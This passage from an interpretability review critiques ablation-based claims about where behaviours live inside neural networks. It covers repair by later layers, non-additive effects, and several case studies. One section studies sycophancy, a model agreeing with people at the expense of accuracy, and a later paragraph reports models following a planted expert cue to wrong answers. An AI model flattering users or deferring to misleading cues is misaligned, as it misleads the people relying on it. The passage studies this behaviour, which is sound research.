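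Rushing and Nanda offer a second defense. To find a circuit, a researcher needs to know only whether each component matters, not exactly how much. Some components matter far more than others, so even a large proportional error seldom changes which ones count. If one head's true effect is 2.0 and another's is 0.05, later layers can repair 70% of the loss from ablating the first head, and its measured effect will still be 0.6, twelve times the second head's.

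They argue this without measuring it, and they acknowledge its limits. On narrow tasks, repair can be complete or even excessive, and borderline components can end up on the wrong side of the cutoff if some receive more repair than others. This is a practical problem in the IOI results, where noising wrongly ranks head 9.6, a name mover and one of the circuit's main heads, 142nd of 144. Circuit research usually studies narrow tasks, where the defense is weakest.

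Mueller argues that the components a search misses won't be random. If models encode some kinds of behavior more redundantly than others, testing one component at a time will systematically hide those kinds. The problem remains when effects come in degrees, as they do in networks, rather than being all-or-nothing, as in the bottle stories, because a small effect can still hide a large role. If either of two neurons alone brings a later unit to 98% of its maximum activation, ablating one lowers that unit's activation by about 2%. Researchers usually then apply a cutoff and conclude that the neuron doesn't matter.

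A third defense is to keep single tests and report how far they fail to add up. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, proposes this for models of gene activity:

residual = total effect − sum of the single-component effects

lower bound on non-additivity = max(0, |residual| − 1.96 × standard error)

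If the total effect is 10, the single effects sum to 4, and the standard error is 1, then the residual is 6 and the bound is about 4, or 40% of the total. In 16 pairs of runs across three tissues, the bound was above zero in 10, and its median ratio to the total effect was 0.725. With a ratio like that, a ranking based on single effects can't be trusted.

The check takes little compute, but positive and negative interactions cancel in the residual, so a value near zero doesn't show that the components act independently.

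### One or two neurons behind a verdict

Ahmad and colleagues make a strong localization claim in their dose study: one or two MLP neurons carry more than half of a true-or-false verdict. They swap the neurons' values between a true statement and its false partner. The score is the right answer's logit lead over the wrong one, summed over both statements.

| Model | Neurons swapped | Score before | Score after | Fall |
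|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

These percentages are out of 200%, because swapping every component's value would turn each statement's run into its partner's. In Llama, that would take the score from 7.78 to −7.78, a fall of twice its original size. Swapping only the neuron's value counts its contribution twice, since the swap removes that contribution and adds its opposite. If contributions add, the Llama neuron supplies about 2.06 of the 7.78, or 26%, and the neurons in the other models supply 27% to 28%.

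That is still a lot for one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands. Later components also partly offset the drop, so the neurons' own signal may be stronger than these figures suggest. But the right answer stayed ahead on average even when the signal was reversed, so the behavior does not depend on these neurons alone.

The result covers four model families, which is good evidence that the pattern is common, but it covers only one kind of prompt and only pairs of statements that each model had judged correctly. It supports the claim that one or two neurons contribute unusually strongly to this verdict, but not the claim that the model's knowledge of what is true is located in them.

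### Heads that are cheap to remove one at a time

When Michel and colleagues removed about 77 heads together, the BLEU score fell by about 6 points, although removing any one of at least 69 of those heads alone had made no significant difference.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review this work together with a study by Voita and colleagues (2019), who removed 79% of the heads they studied in another translation model and lost only 0.15 BLEU points. The two losses are not directly comparable because the studies used different methods as well as different models. Voita and colleagues learned which heads to switch off during training, so the remaining weights could adjust, while Michel and colleagues left the weights unchanged.

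Kadem and Zheng connect the problem to Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) widely used test of explanations. Under this test, removing the parts listed as important should do a lot of damage, and removing the parts listed as unimportant should do little. The test relies on each part having the same effect whether or not the others are present. If the effects depend on one another, removing any single head from a list of unimportant heads can do little damage even though removing all of them together does a lot.

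### Three kinds of sycophancy

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) looked for the sites of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it three personas, one that agrees out of warmth, one out of a wish for approval, and one out of fear of conflict. Across 948 situations, they found directions in the residual stream that distinguish each persona from a neutral one.

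Adding eight of these directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behavior for the approval-seeking persona, 86% for the warm one and 40% for the conflict-avoiding one. Removing such directions from a run with the persona had hardly any effect. On a scale where 0 is the effect of removing random directions and 1 is the effect of zeroing a whole layer, no score exceeded 0.07. So the directions can be enough to produce a persona's behavior, but they aren't necessary for it.

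The design of the test may be enough to explain the low scores, which Jain and colleagues attribute to redundancy. They removed the directions in only one layer and only at the last token, so later layers could still read the persona instructions in the prompt. Zeroing a whole layer also does damage unrelated to sycophancy, so a score of 0.07 doesn't mean that the directions account for 7% of the behavior.

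The effect was also more consistent across inputs for the approval-seeking persona than for the warm one. Across situations, the approval-seeking persona's effect had a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.34. The warm persona's effect had a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 2.30, so its average describes few individual situations well.

Jain and colleagues also ablated attention heads individually, in pairs and in groups. Of 96 heads in six layers, 26 affected the warm persona at least 1.5 times as much as the other two personas, and no head was specific to either of those two. The table shows the effects on the warm persona, measured as KL divergence from the model's original predictions.

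| Heads ablated | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| Six top-priority heads | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.18 |
| Ten top-priority heads | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.96 |

They interpret a ratio above 1 as cooperation and a ratio below 1 as redundancy, meaning that the heads compensate for one another. But heads that back each other up would give a ratio above 1, as in the OR circuit, and heads can't compensate for each other when all of them are ablated.

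The ratios may not reflect any interaction. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two heads each shift the logits by one unit and these shifts add. If they push in the same direction, each has an effect of 1 alone, and their joint effect is 2² = 4, twice the sum. If they push in opposite directions, the joint effect is 0. Two heads with no interaction can therefore have any ratio from 0 to 2, and all six pairs that Jain and colleagues report fall in that range. Testing for backups would require a score on which independent effects add, such as a logit difference.

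### "Regulatory" heads in a model of cells

The single-cell study tests whether some heads are labeled correctly. Geneformer is a transformer trained on the activity of genes in individual cells, and biologists have used its attention patterns to infer which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention matched known pairs of regulators and targets. The test used scores computed from attention to predict which genes change when an experiment suppresses one gene.

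| Heads ablated | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

Ablating top-ranked heads never caused a statistically significant loss, but ablating 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones and that the computation is spread redundantly across the network.

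A simpler explanation may be that the ablated models were scored on attention in layer 13, so removing anything later could not affect the result. The baseline of 0.704 is the same as the score for attention in that layer, which Kendiukhov had chosen in advance as the main one, and ablating all 18 heads in layer 14 or the MLP in layer 15 gave exactly the baseline score. Attention in later layers matches the known regulators best, so many of the top-ranked heads probably come too late to affect the score, while a random set includes early heads. Removing the top-ranked heads did change the model's output, by 23 times as much as removing random heads.

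The score is also a poor measure of regulation. The variation in a gene's activity between cells, which can be calculated without a neural network, predicts the affected genes with an AUC of 0.881. Adding attention to a few such simple measures did not improve the predictions. The experiment is therefore good evidence against treating these attention patterns as maps of gene regulation, but weak evidence about where in the network the relevant computation happens.

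### The wording each kind of evidence supports

An unqualified "lives in" would need support for all five claims, and none of these four cases provides it. More limited statements are available for each kind of result:

| Result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Ablating A lowers the score | "On these prompts, the model loses this much without A while its other parts can react." |
| Ablating A changes nothing | "The model doesn't need A while its other parts are intact." |
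| Restoring A raises the score in a corrupted run | "A's clean output is enough to recover this much of the behavior." |
| Ablating A matters only when later components are frozen | "A contributes in the intact model, and later components can make up for its loss." |
| Ablating A matters only after B is ablated | "A can partly replace B." |
| A search finds no other site | "No other component among those tested could produce the behavior." |
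| A probe reads the property from A | "A's output contains this information in a form the probe can use." |
| Training A alone produces the behavior | "Changing A is enough when the other weights stay as they are." |

Even the limited statements need suitable controls. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. Three models then chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh also tested whether the models used the cue again when explaining their choice. In the strongest case, changing the activations along a direction that encoded the cue had a larger effect than changing them along a matched random direction. But a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which answer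 the cue named.

Eftekharizadeh recommends reporting a failed test as "not established" for that site, intervention and measure, because the model may use the information through another route.
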